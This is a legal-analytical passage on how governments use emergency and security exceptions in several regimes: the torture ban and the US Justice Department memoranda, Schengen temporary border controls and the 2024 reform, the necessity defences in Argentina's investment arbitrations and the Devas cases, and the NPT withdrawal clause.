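Governments rarely try to suspend these rights openly, according to Binder and colleagues. It is easier to argue that a particular practice falls outside the ban.

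In 1971 the security forces in Northern Ireland used five techniques on fourteen detainees: hooding, continuous noise, standing against a wall for hours, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and drink. The European Commission of Human Rights unanimously called this torture. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978) the Strasbourg court disagreed by thirteen votes to four. It found the treatment inhuman and degrading, but reserved the "special stigma" of torture for deliberate treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering.

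Britain still lost, because the European Convention bans both torture and inhuman treatment absolutely. The distinction between them matters more under the Convention against Torture. That convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but its no-exceptions rule, Article 2(2), mentions only torture. A government that can classify a method as merely inhuman can at least argue that the rule does not apply.

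Lawyers at the US Justice Department used this gap in a memorandum of 1 August 2002, signed by Jay Bybee, on the American law that makes torture a crime. They concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", a standard they took from statutes on health benefits. Mental harm had to last for months or years. They cited *Ireland v United Kingdom* as evidence that many harsh methods fall short of torture. They also argued that necessity or the president's powers as commander-in-chief could excuse an interrogator, although Article 2(2) plainly rules out such excuses. In a second memorandum that day, they approved waterboarding, or simulated drowning, for a detainee held by the CIA.

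The department withdrew the first memorandum in 2004 after it leaked, but in May 2005 its lawyers again approved waterboarding. The UN's Committee against Torture rejected the American position in 2006. It listed waterboarding, shackling in painful positions and using dogs to frighten prisoners as torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

A government can also leave the definition unchanged but ignore the ban in practice. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022. In its notice, the government did not claim a right to mistreat prisoners, but the authorities deprived detainees of adequate food, water, bedding and light.

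### Whether the floors hold

The statistics are discouraging. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used worldwide data from 1981 to 2008 to test whether human rights violations rose while a derogation from the Covenant was in force.

| Type of government | Rights that states may suspend | Rights that states may not suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | More violations | More violations |
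| Anocracies (part democratic, part autocratic) | More violations of some | More violations of some |
| Democracies | No significant change | No significant change |

Neumayer concludes that the Covenant fails to protect these rights where they most need it. Richards and Clay's *An Umbrella With Holes* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a different test, which covered seven non-derogable rights in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004 and included emergencies that governments had declared only domestically. It called the protection "anemic, at best".

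In democracies, violations of the rights that governments were allowed to suspend did not rise significantly either. Domestic courts and voters may have been restraining these governments, so the result is not clear evidence that the ban on suspending other rights works. The result for autocracies does not rule out some effect, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved in the same emergencies without the ban.

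Data from the pandemic are mixed. *Pandemic Pass?* found no overall difference on these rights between governments that derogated and those that did not. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the same researchers, looked separately at countries where democracy was in decline and found that governments there that did not formally derogate were likely to commit major violations of rights such as the right to life and freedom from torture. Derogating may have brought useful scrutiny, or governments planning serious abuse may have seen no reason to announce an emergency to the UN.

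## Temporary border controls in the Schengen area

The Schengen Borders Code limits temporary border controls to periods set in days and months. Six countries have nevertheless kept such controls for more than ten years, mostly by starting a new period whenever the old one ended. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, sets no time limit on a derogation, so Britain could keep one in place over Northern Ireland for decades.

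The Schengen area covers most of the EU plus Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. People of any nationality may cross the borders between its members at any point without a check. The code that contains this rule and its exceptions is an EU regulation rather than a treaty, so governments can change it by majority vote with the European Parliament's agreement, as they did in 2024.

### The exceptions in 2016

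Articles 25 to 29 of the code, as it stood in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gave governments three ways to bring back controls, all as a last resort.

The ordinary procedure, in Article 25, required a "serious threat to public policy or internal security". A government could impose controls for 30 days, or for as long as it could foresee the threat lasting, and renew them for up to 30 days at a time, to a maximum of six months in total. It had to notify the other members and the European Commission, the EU's executive, at least four weeks ahead, unless the need arose later. It also had to give its reasons, the borders affected and the dates. If the Commission doubted that the controls were necessary or proportionate, it had to issue an opinion, but it could not forbid them.

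In emergencies, Article 28 let a government reintroduce border controls immediately and give notice at the same time. The controls could last ten days at first and two months at most.

Article 29 applied when persistent failings at the area's external border put the whole system at risk. If the Commission proposed controls, the Council, where ministers from the member governments meet, could recommend them. The controls could last up to six months at a time and two years in total.

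None of these procedures involved compensation. A government had four weeks after lifting its controls to report on how they had worked, so one that never lifted them did not have to report.

### Restarting the clock

The European Commission's *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026) lists 36 notifications in the nine years before September 2015, most of them for summits, football championships and similar events. Iceland twice checked flights because Hells Angels were coming to Reykjavik, and in September 2009 France controlled five border crossings for less than seven hours during a Basque demonstration. These threats ended by themselves, so governments had little reason to test the time limits.

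Schengen states filed another 464 notifications of temporary border controls between September 2015 and 10 August 2026. About 185 of these cited COVID-19. Six countries filed 154 to prolong controls they had introduced during the refugee crisis and after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

| Country | Controls began | Notifications | First reason | Main reasons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | September 2015 | 28 | Influx of people seeking protection | Irregular migration, strain on asylum reception, wars in Ukraine and the Middle East |
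| Germany (Austrian border) | September 2015 | 27 | Influx of people seeking protection | Irregular migration, smuggling, strain on asylum reception |
| Denmark | January 2016 | 26 | Unexpected migration | Russian sabotage, terrorism, organised crime |
| Sweden | November 2015 | 25 | Unprecedented influx of people | Organised crime, foreign states using gangs, Islamist violence |
| France | November 2015 | 24 | UN climate conference | Jihadist threat, antisemitic attacks, people smuggling |
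| Norway | November 2015 | 24 | Unexpected migration | Russian sabotage, threats to the energy sector |

Germany prolonged its border controls by changing their legal basis. It began checks on 13 September 2015 under the emergency procedure and reached the two-month limit by 13 November. The next day it switched to the ordinary procedure, which gave it six months, until 13 May 2016. On 12 May the Council issued the first of four recommendations under Article 29, which covered Germany, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Norway. The last recommendation expired on 11 November 2017, and the next day Germany returned to the ordinary procedure for two consecutive six-month periods. Salomon (2025), in *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given its Ruling*, describes the same sequence for the five countries as a group.

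All five countries justified restarting border controls in November 2017 by citing the security situation in Europe and "continuous significant secondary movements", meaning that people who had entered one Schengen country were travelling on to another. By calling the movements continuous, the countries more or less conceded that the threat was not new.

France kept its border controls in place by citing a series of threats, without relying on the Council's recommendations. The controls began with the Paris climate conference and continued under the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks. France then cited the Euro 2016 football championship and the Tour de France, followed by the attack in Nice. From January 2017 it cited a "persistent terrorist threat".

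### A fine of €36

In August 2019 Stefan Salomon, the legal scholar who wrote that study, refused to show his travel documents at the Austrian border and told the police officer that the controls were against EU law. Austria fined him €36. He challenged both the fine and a second border check, carried out that November, in a regional court in Styria, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in *NW v Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark*.

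The Court's Advocate General, who gives it independent advice, proposed interpreting the rules to allow controls to last longer than six months, under particularly strict conditions, if a serious threat persisted (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Cases C-368/20 and C-369/20*, 2021).

The judges disagreed in their ruling of 26 April 2022, which is summarised in a Court of Justice of the European Union press release (2022). Six months was the maximum, including all renewals, because the EU's legislators had thought it long enough for a government to find other ways of dealing with a threat. A government could begin another six months immediately only if it faced a new serious threat, distinct from the original one. The same condition applied after two years of controls under Council recommendations. Austria did not appear to have shown any new threat since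 November 2017, though the Court left the final decision on that to the Styrian judges. It added that a country cannot punish someone for refusing to show a passport at an unlawful check.

The ruling left open how different a threat must be to count as new. Within days of the ruling, Cebulak (2022) pointed out in *Schengen Restored* that this gave governments room to decide this for themselves.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, interpreted the requirement of a new threat broadly. In July 2022 it rejected a challenge by migrants' rights groups to the French controls for May to October of that year. It held that a threat is new if it differs in kind from the earlier one, or if fresh events have changed how immediate, extensive or substantial it is. Almost any terrorist threat will meet the second criterion after six months. France had described the threat as "continuous"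 when it notified the Commission of those controls. From its next notification onward, it referred to "new terrorist threats".

Austria also kept its border controls, citing a "new threat situation" in its notification for May 2024. Some of the reasons it gave were new, such as the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, but it had been citing migration through the Balkans and pressure on its asylum system for years. Salomon found that none of the governments he studied complied with the judgment.

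In March 2025 the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court ruled in favour of an Austrian academic whom German police had checked at the border in June 2022. The court treated the time limits on border controls as absolute and considered only the reasons in Germany's notification, which were secondary movements and the situation at the external borders. Germany had cited the same two reasons since 2019. The duty to state reasons therefore had some force, as it did for France in the *Domenjoud* case. But the ruling came nearly three years after the check and did not stop the controls.

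### The 2024 reform

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1717 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaced most of these exceptions.

| Situation | Limit in 2016 | Limit since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen threat | 2 months | 3 months |
| Foreseeable threat | 6 months | 2 years, or 3 in a "major exceptional situation" |
| Failings at the external border, on the Council's recommendation | 2 years | 2 years |
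| Major public health emergency, with the Council's authorisation | No separate procedure | 6 months at a time, for as long as the emergency lasts |

A government that wants to continue border controls beyond six months must submit a risk assessment of how the threat is likely to develop and how long it is expected to last. It must also report on the controls every 12 months while they remain in place. Once an extension brings the total to 12 months, the Commission must give an opinion on whether the controls are necessary and proportionate, and whether the government has properly explored the alternatives.

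To keep controls in place beyond two years, a government must show that other measures do not work and, where appropriate, set out how it plans to end the controls. The Commission then has three months to issue a new opinion. This procedure allows a six-month extension. The government can then extend the controls for a final six months, and the Commission must make a recommendation on that second extension. None of these opinions is binding.

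The reform also lists "sudden large-scale unauthorised movements" of non-EU nationals as a possible threat. The test is demanding as written, because the movements must put a substantial strain on well-prepared authorities and be likely to endanger the Schengen area as a whole.

Salomon argues that governments and the Commission changed the code to escape the judgment, and so legalised a plainly unlawful practice. The chronology only partly supports this. Before the Court ruled, the Commission had already suggested doubling the six-month limit, in *The Updated Schengen Rules* (2017), and in 2021 had proposed the text that became the reform. But the Council adopted its position on 10 June 2022, just over six weeks after the judgment, according to European Sources Online. By then every government knew that without a reform, its long-running controls were probably unlawful.

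The word "legalised" seems fair as regards duration. The basic limit is four times what it was, and a government can reach it without claiming that anything has changed. The procedure is stricter, but a government can still complete it if it is willing to write reports and ignore opinions.

The new definition of a continuing threat could prove more important. Under Article 25(3), the same threat persists if a government justifies an extension on the same grounds as the original controls. Those controls therefore count towards the limit of two or three years, but a government that gives different grounds can argue that the period starts again. Governments already choose their words with the law in mind. France cited "new" threats when *NW* required them. In 2026, when an old threat could justify two years of controls, France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway all reported "continued" threats.

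### Germany since September 2024

Germany has had controls on its borders with Poland, Czechia and Switzerland since October 2023, in addition to those with Austria. On 16 September 2024 it extended them to France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark, so that they covered all its land borders. It cited irregular migration, smuggling and a shortage of accommodation for refugees.

In May 2025 a new government under Friedrich Merz told the police to turn back asylum seekers at these borders as well. On 2 June the Berlin Administrative Court ruled in favour of three Somalis whom the police had sent back to Poland. The court found that Germany first had to carry out the EU procedure that determines which country is responsible for an asylum claim, and that it had not shown an emergency that would justify skipping it. The government said the decision applied only to those three people,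 and it continued to turn others away.

In a French case in 2023, the Court of Justice similarly ruled that a country that reintroduces border controls must still apply the EU's safeguards for people it wants to remove. The European Commission later observed that countries applied this ruling in different ways.

On 2 June 2026 the Commission issued opinions on nine countries: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia and Sweden. The EUAA's *EU Commission issues opinions on prolonged reintroduction of internal border controls* explains that the Commission had to do so because these countries' controls had lasted more than 12 months. By then, the controls on Germany's western borders had lasted more than 20 months, so an opinion had little time to have any effect before the two-year limit. The Commission recommended that all nine countries work towards phasing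 out their controls, according to Wahl (2026), in *Commission*.

Slovenia's controls ended nine days later, just before the EU's new asylum rules took effect, and Slovenia had notified no new ones by 10 August. At the end of July, Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, announced an extension of German controls, partly because of recent events in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Innenminister Dobrindt verlängert Grenzkontrollen* (2026). They are now due to last until at least mid-March 2027, according to Tageblatt's *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März* (2026).

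Germany is due to check travellers at its land borders throughout December 2026, even though the controls on its western borders reached the two-year limit on 15 September. The extension is lawful only if there is a major exceptional situation or a new threat. If it rests on an exceptional situation, the western controls must end by September 2027. The controls on the Austrian border are harder to defend. Counted from 2015, they had passed three years long before the reform, so they can be justified only if the count restarted at some point.

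France, Denmark, Sweden and Norway face the same problem. The border control periods they had notified by August ended on 31 October or 11 November 2026, exactly two years after their first full renewals under the new rules.

### The governments' case

Governments reply that a threat can continue after a deadline has passed. Terrorist networks and smuggling gangs last for years, and the EU's treaties leave internal security to national governments. The Advocate General found this argument persuasive, and the preamble to the 2024 reform also states that a serious threat "is not necessarily limited in time". Governments also say that they gave up border checks on the understanding that the external border would be secure.

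The Commission accepts that governments' concerns about security and migration are legitimate. Their claim that only border controls can address these concerns is weaker. The Commission compared the existing controls to occasional police checks and thought that other measures could gradually replace them "with relative ease", as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area*. Governments could answer that such light controls do little harm, but then it is difficult to see why they are a last resort.

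Slovakia, Czechia and Poland lifted their temporary border controls between January and March 2024, after only a few months. Poland reintroduced controls on its borders with Germany and Lithuania in July 2025, and complained of a growing number of irregular migrants on its side of the German border.

### Why the Commission did not sue

The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It had a strong case after *NW* but chose to talk to the governments instead. Its Schengen coordinator began an informal dialogue with them in autumn 2022, and formal consultations followed in 2023.

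The Commission's past actions probably made it awkward to sue governments over the controls. The Council's recommendations of 2016 and 2017 were based on Commission proposals, and since 2017 the Commission had been trying to extend the time limit that it would have accused governments of breaking. It also needed those governments' votes for the reform and for the new asylum rules. The European Commission's *Temporary Reintroduction of Border Control* still calls the decision to bring back controls a "prerogative of the Member States", subject to Commission monitoring. The 2024 regulation expressly preserves the Commission's power to sue at any time, so the obstacle to suing is political.

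Governments can also sue each other under EU law, but they have not done so over these controls. Travellers and commuters can go to a national court, unlike the car buyers who paid more because of voluntary export restraints, but a win usually brings only a cancelled fine or a declaration about a single check.

Some governments seem to prefer responding to border controls with controls of their own. On 1 August 2026 Italy introduced controls on flights and ferries from Spain because of the events in Ceuta. A week later Spain did the same for flights and ferries from Italy, citing the risk of secondary movements.

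## Argentina's 2001 crisis and the defence of necessity

Investment treaties let foreign investors claim damages directly from a government before a panel of arbitrators, and an award can exceed $100 million. More than 40 investors brought claims against Argentina over its handling of the economic crisis that peaked in 2001. Argentina argued that the emergency justified its actions, but tribunals that applied the same treaty to the same crisis disagreed about whether it did.

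### Gas tariffs in dollars

In 1991, after a period of hyperinflation, Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law, and from 1992 one peso was worth one dollar. The government was selling state companies, including the gas monopoly, and wanted foreign buyers. It promised that gas companies could set their tariffs in dollars, convert them into pesos when they billed customers, and adjust them twice a year in line with American producer prices. Under their licences, the government could not freeze tariffs or change the basic rules without the company's consent. In November 1991, Argentina signed an investment treaty with the United States.

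American energy companies invested on these terms. CMS bought 29.42 per cent of TGN, a gas pipeline company, and LG&E bought shares in three gas distributors.

A recession began in 1998. By January 2000 prices were rising in the United States and falling in Argentina, so the formula required higher gas tariffs during the recession. The companies twice agreed to postpone the increase. In August 2000 a federal judge suspended the second agreement at the request of the national ombudsman, and the adjustments never resumed.

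The *Decision on Liability* (2006), issued in LG&E's case by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, describes what followed. On 1 December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals to stop a run on the banks. Dozens of people died in riots and looting, and the president resigned on 20 December. Several successors took office and left within days, and the country defaulted on its debt. Unemployment reached almost 25 per cent, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food.

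The Emergency Law of 6 January 2002 ended the peso's peg to the dollar, abolished dollar tariffs and their link to American prices, and converted existing tariffs at one peso to the dollar. A gas company that had charged $10 could now charge 10 pesos, worth $2.78 at the exchange rate of 3.6 that CMS used in its claim. TGN still owed its foreign lenders dollars. Argentina answered that TGN had chosen to borrow in dollars, and that its own 1995 prospectus had warned investors about devaluation.

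### An exception and an excuse

One of the two defences Argentina relied on was Article XI of its treaty with the United States. This non-precluded-measures clause states that the treaty does not bar measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for protecting a party's "essential security interests".

Argentina's other defence was the state of necessity in general international law, which Hungary had pleaded in the Danube dam case. Lawyers usually take its conditions from Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but both sides in the CMS case accepted that Article 25 reflected customary law.

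| | Article XI of the treaty | Article 25 on necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | No breach | A breach, but with an excuse |
| Test | The measure was necessary for public order or essential security | The measure was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril |
| Harm to others | Not mentioned | No serious harm to an essential interest of the other state or of the international community |
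| State's own part in the crisis | Not mentioned | No plea if the state contributed to the situation |
| Compensation | Not mentioned | Left open by Article 27 |

Article 25 is deliberately hard to satisfy. According to the Commission's commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. A state that contributed to the crisis loses the plea only if its contribution was substantial.

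Under Article 27, a successful plea of necessity leaves open whether the state owes compensation for the losses it caused. An exception such as Article XI should normally rule out compensation, because a state acting within the exception has not broken the treaty.

### Five awards

| Case | Date of ruling | Was Argentina's defence accepted? | Damages, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | May 2005 | No | $133.2 million |
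| LG&E | October 2006 | Yes, for almost 17 months | More than $50 million |
| Enron | May 2007 | No | $106.2 million |
| Sempra | September 2007 | No | $128 million |
| Continental Casualty | September 2008 | Yes, for nearly everything | $2.8 million |

The CMS tribunal found that Argentina had not expropriated the company's investment, but had treated it unfairly and broken specific promises. It agreed that an economic crisis could threaten essential security and that this one was severe, but thought it had fallen short of "total economic and social collapse". The Emergency Law was not the only possible response, because economists had suggested others, such as adopting the dollar outright or subsidising the people and industries affected. The tribunal also held that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis.

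These are all conditions of Article 25. The CMS tribunal discussed Article XI at length but never separately asked whether the measures were necessary for public order. It added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if the plea had succeeded. But the crisis did affect the damages. CMS had asked for $261.1 million, based on forecasts that assumed demand for gas would hold up. The tribunal thought demand would have fallen in the crisis even if the dollar tariffs had stayed in place.

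Seventeen months later, the LG&E tribunal started from the treaty instead. It held that Article XI excused Argentina from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, reasoning that economic collapse can be as serious as a military invasion. It considered freezing tariffs a legitimate response, even if the government had others available. Officials had drafted the Emergency Law in six days and could not have assessed thousands of utility contracts one by one. LG&E had to bear its losses for the excused period, but Argentina owed damages for the time before and after. IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts the eventual sum at more than $50 million.

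The LG&E tribunal declined to use the Emergency Law to decide how long the emergency lasted, because Congress had extended the law several times. It remarked that Argentina had spent more time in declared emergencies than out of them. The tribunal ended the exemption with the election of President Néstor Kirchner, a date that is hard to defend because Kirchner came second in the first round, on 27 April, and won only in May, when Carlos Menem withdrew. The CMS tribunal considered the crisis less serious than the LG&E tribunal did, but thought it had lasted until late 2004 or early 2005.

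The LG&E tribunal also considered Article 25 and thought Argentina met its conditions, but this part of the decision is weak. The tribunal called an economic recovery package "the only means" of responding while conceding that Argentina could have designed it in several ways. It also found that LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, although a state pleading an excuse would normally have to show that it meets the conditions.

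Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether the split between the two tribunals was necessary. The difference in judges does not fully explain it, since Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals and signed both rulings.

The next two tribunals sided with CMS. Enron part-owned another gas pipeline company, and Sempra had stakes in two gas distributors. Both tribunals reasoned that the treaty did not define necessity, so they had to take its conditions from customary law, and that Argentina had not met them. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* notes that several pages of the two awards are almost identical. *Argentina es otra vez condenada en un proceso arbitral*, a report on the Enron award by the Argentine law firm Marval, pointed out that LG&E was still the only case in which the defence had succeeded. Sempra was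 due $172 million, including interest up to the date of the award, according to its lawyers, King & Spalding (2007).

Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals that rejected the defence, in CMS, Enron and Sempra, so the three-to-one majority against it is less clear than it looks. Albert Jan van den Berg, who had accepted the defence in LG&E, joined in rejecting it in Enron eight months later. The Enron tribunal did not have to follow LG&E, because investment awards do not bind later tribunals.

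Continental Casualty, an American insurer, had an Argentine subsidiary whose bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds lost most of their value in the crisis. Vis-Dunbar (2008) reported in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic* that Continental sought $112 million and won $2.8 million. The award covered treasury bills that Argentina restructured in December 2004, long after the worst of the crisis had passed.

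The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* explains that the tribunal took its test of necessity from trade law. Article XX of GATT permits measures "necessary" for aims such as protecting health. WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure that would have worked as well. An alternative that exists only in theory doesn't count. The tribunal justified using this test on the ground that Article XI descends from American treaties that had followed GATT's wording.

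This test is more workable than the "only way" test, because economists can nearly always think of another policy. But the comparison with trade has a weakness, because WTO remedies do not cover past losses, whereas an investor's claim is mainly about them and a lenient test can defeat that claim entirely.

### Three annulments, three theories

The parties cannot appeal an ICSID award. Either side can ask a new three-member committee to annul it, but only on five grounds, which include a manifest excess of powers and a failure to state reasons but not an ordinary mistake of law.

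The CMS committee ruled in September 2007 that the tribunal had confused two rules, Article XI of the treaty and Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. James Crawford, who had steered those Articles to completion, was a member of the committee. A tribunal must first ask whether Article XI applies, because if it does, the state has not broken the treaty. Article 25 matters only if there is a breach to excuse. The committee called the confusion a manifest error of law and said that an appeal court would have had to reconsider the award. It nevertheless let the $133.2 million stand because the tribunal had applied Article XI, although badly. IISD records that Argentina won on only one point. The committee annulled the finding on broken promises for lack of reasons, but the finding of unfair treatment was enough to support the damages.

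The Sempra committee drew the opposite conclusion about much the same mistake. It reasoned that a tribunal that substitutes Article 25 for Article XI has failed to apply the treaty at all, which is a manifest excess of powers. It annulled the entire award on 29 June 2010, as Peterson reported that day in *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* (2010).

A month later the Enron committee annulled the damages in that case for a different reason. It found that the tribunal had not properly applied Article 25, though it did not object to the tribunal's merging of the two defences. The tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without deciding what "only way" means in law. It had not decided whether a lawful alternative counts if it is less likely to work, or how much room a government has to choose when it must act before anyone knows which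 option will work. It had also failed to decide whether a state "contributes" to a crisis whenever its policies help cause it, or only when it is at fault.

Those are good questions, but the committee did not answer them, and its review came close to being an appeal. Enron and Sempra both filed their claims again. In September 2011 a fourth committee left the Continental award in place.

Argentina therefore had to pay CMS in full on reasoning that the annulment committee considered legally wrong, while Sempra lost its entire award because its tribunal had reasoned in nearly the same way. Later review can correct a government that exaggerates an emergency, but these rulings gave governments little guidance on what they may do in the next emergency.

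### One test or two

The argument for treating the treaty clause and the customary defence of necessity as separate seems stronger. Their wording differs, and a treaty clause that only repeated customary law would add nothing, since a state can plead necessity without it. The CMS committee and the Continental tribunal both took this view.

The Enron and Sempra tribunals had a practical reason to rely on customary law, which supplied a ready definition of the vague word "necessary" in Article XI. Investors also argued that the treaty's exceptions should be narrow because a crisis is when they need its protection. That argument is a reason to read Article XI carefully, but it does not justify adding conditions that the two governments left out. A tribunal can consult customary law to interpret "necessary" without substituting the customary test for the treaty's own term.

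The tribunals mostly agreed that Argentina could not decide for itself whether the treaty's clause applied. Argentina called Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American law professor, who argued that the United States regarded such clauses as self-judging and that Argentina should have the same benefit. José Alvarez, the investors' expert, replied that the treaty must state such a power, as GATT's security exception does. The tribunals accepted Alvarez's argument. The LG&E tribunal noted that the United States did not openly treat such clauses as self-judging until 1992, after it had signed the treaty with Argentina.

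The tribunals differed over how closely to review Argentina's defence. The CMS tribunal insisted on fully reviewing whether the conditions were met. The LG&E tribunal said that a test of good faith would not differ much from its own analysis. That is hard to accept, because a government can act in good faith and still be wrong about what is necessary. The Continental tribunal made the final decision itself but allowed the government a significant margin of appreciation, much as the European Court of Human Rights does with derogations.

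The argument about Argentina's own contribution is harder to resolve. The International Monetary Fund had supported the peg, which had ended hyperinflation and attracted the investors who later sued. If adopting such a policy counts as causing the crisis, hardly any government could plead necessity in an economic emergency, because domestic policy contributes to every such emergency. But ignoring a state's own conduct entirely would let a government borrow recklessly and pass the losses on to foreigners.

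Treating Article XI as separate from the customary defence of necessity does not settle whether a state that contributed to a crisis can rely on the article. In *El Paso v Argentina* (2011), another gas and electricity case under the same treaty, the tribunal treated Article XI as a rule of its own. A majority still held that Argentina could not rely on it, because a general principle of law stops a party from benefiting from a situation it helped create. The best test may be fault, under which a tribunal would ask whether the policy was reasonable when the government adopted it, regardless of how it turned out.

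### Collecting the money

Argentina left some awards unpaid, arguing that their holders had to apply to its own courts for payment, which they refused to do. In March 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences, which had let some of its exports enter duty-free, because it had not paid two awards won by American companies. One was the CMS award, which CMS had sold in 2008 to an investment firm, Blue Ridge Investments.

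In October 2013 Argentina settled five awards, including those of CMS and Continental Casualty. The award holders gave up roughly a quarter of what they were owed and took government bonds for the rest. CMS had filed its request for arbitration on 26 July 2001, according to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), so the case took more than twelve years from claim to settlement.

### Later treaties and the Devas awards

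The United States now writes self-judging clauses into its investment treaties. Its 2004 model treaty protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security, and its treaties with Uruguay and Rwanda use the same wording. A footnote in its trade agreement with Peru, signed in 2006, goes further by stating that if a government invokes the security exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". That seems to prevent the tribunal from checking even whether the government acted in good faith.

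American policy began to move toward self-judging clauses before the Argentine awards, after the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua in 1986 and held that a similar clause was not self-judging. The newer American clauses also leave out public order. To invoke one, a government facing riots over frozen bank accounts would have to describe the riots as a threat to its essential security, though it could largely decide for itself whether they were.

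India's experience shows how much a single word can matter in clauses that are not self-judging. In 2005 Devas agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. In 2011 the government cancelled the deal, saying that it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and Deutsche Telekom, a German shareholder, brought separate cases under different treaties.

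India's treaty with Mauritius exempted action "directed to" protecting essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal hearing the Mauritian investors' claim held that this exemption covered the 60 per cent of the spectrum it attributed to military needs, and that India had expropriated the investors' interest in the rest. India's treaty with Germany exempted restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for security. In 2017 the tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case found that India had not shown that cancelling the whole deal was necessary, since it also wanted the spectrum for civilian uses. The tribunal gave India no partial exemption. The Mauritian investors won about $111 million in 2020 and Deutsche Telekom about $93 million.

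India had meanwhile adopted a model treaty with a self-judging security clause, and from 2016 it gave notice to end most of its investment treaties. Devas was only part of the reason, since other investors had also won cases against India.

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court revived an attempt to enforce a separate award of $562.5 million, which Devas had won against Antrix for breach of contract. The court decided only that American courts could have jurisdiction over Antrix without proof of substantial contacts with the United States. It did not consider whether India's security needs had justified the cancellation.

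## Withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets each party decide for itself whether it has grounds to leave, much as newer American investment treaties let a government decide what its security requires. But a party that leaves must send its reasons to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Only North Korea has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, and the other parties have never agreed on whether it succeeded in leaving.

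The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The inspection agreements that the treaty requires last only while a state is a party, so withdrawal ends a state's obligations under them as well as its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

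### The wording of Article X.1

Under Article X.1, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The word "decides" makes the clause self-judging. The treaty doesn't define "extraordinary events" or "supreme interests", or say what counts as related to its subject matter. A rival's nuclear test clearly would and a banking crisis would not, but many events are harder to classify. "Supreme interests" suggests something close to national survival. Some draft AI treaties now copy the wording of Article X.1.

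The party must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, which is shorter than the usual six or twelve. The notice must include a statement of the extraordinary events that the party "regards as" having jeopardised its interests, so this requirement is also based on the party's own view.

Most of this wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), by George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, describes the wording's origins. Britain and the United States first proposed a list of specific grounds for leaving the test ban, including a violation by another party and a test by a state outside the treaty that endangered the withdrawing state. Their proposal would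 also have let a party that wanted to leave call a conference to assess the situation. The Americans needed an exit because some senators would want to resume testing if China, which nobody expected to join, began to test. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, thought any state could leave a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and did not want a text that hinted at China. The two sides compromised on the phrase about extraordinary events, which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one.

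For the NPT, the two superpowers kept this text and added the duties to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, record the objections. Brazil argued that leaving a treaty was not automatically the Council's business, and that some Council members would not be parties to the NPT. Romania wanted to delete the requirement to state reasons, which it thought were a matter for the withdrawing government alone. The American delegate replied in February 1968 that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. In March the Soviet delegate added that the Council would do its job better if it heard the reasons directly from the withdrawing state. Bunn and Timerbaev think the three-month notice period was meant to give Council members time to gather information and negotiate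 a response.

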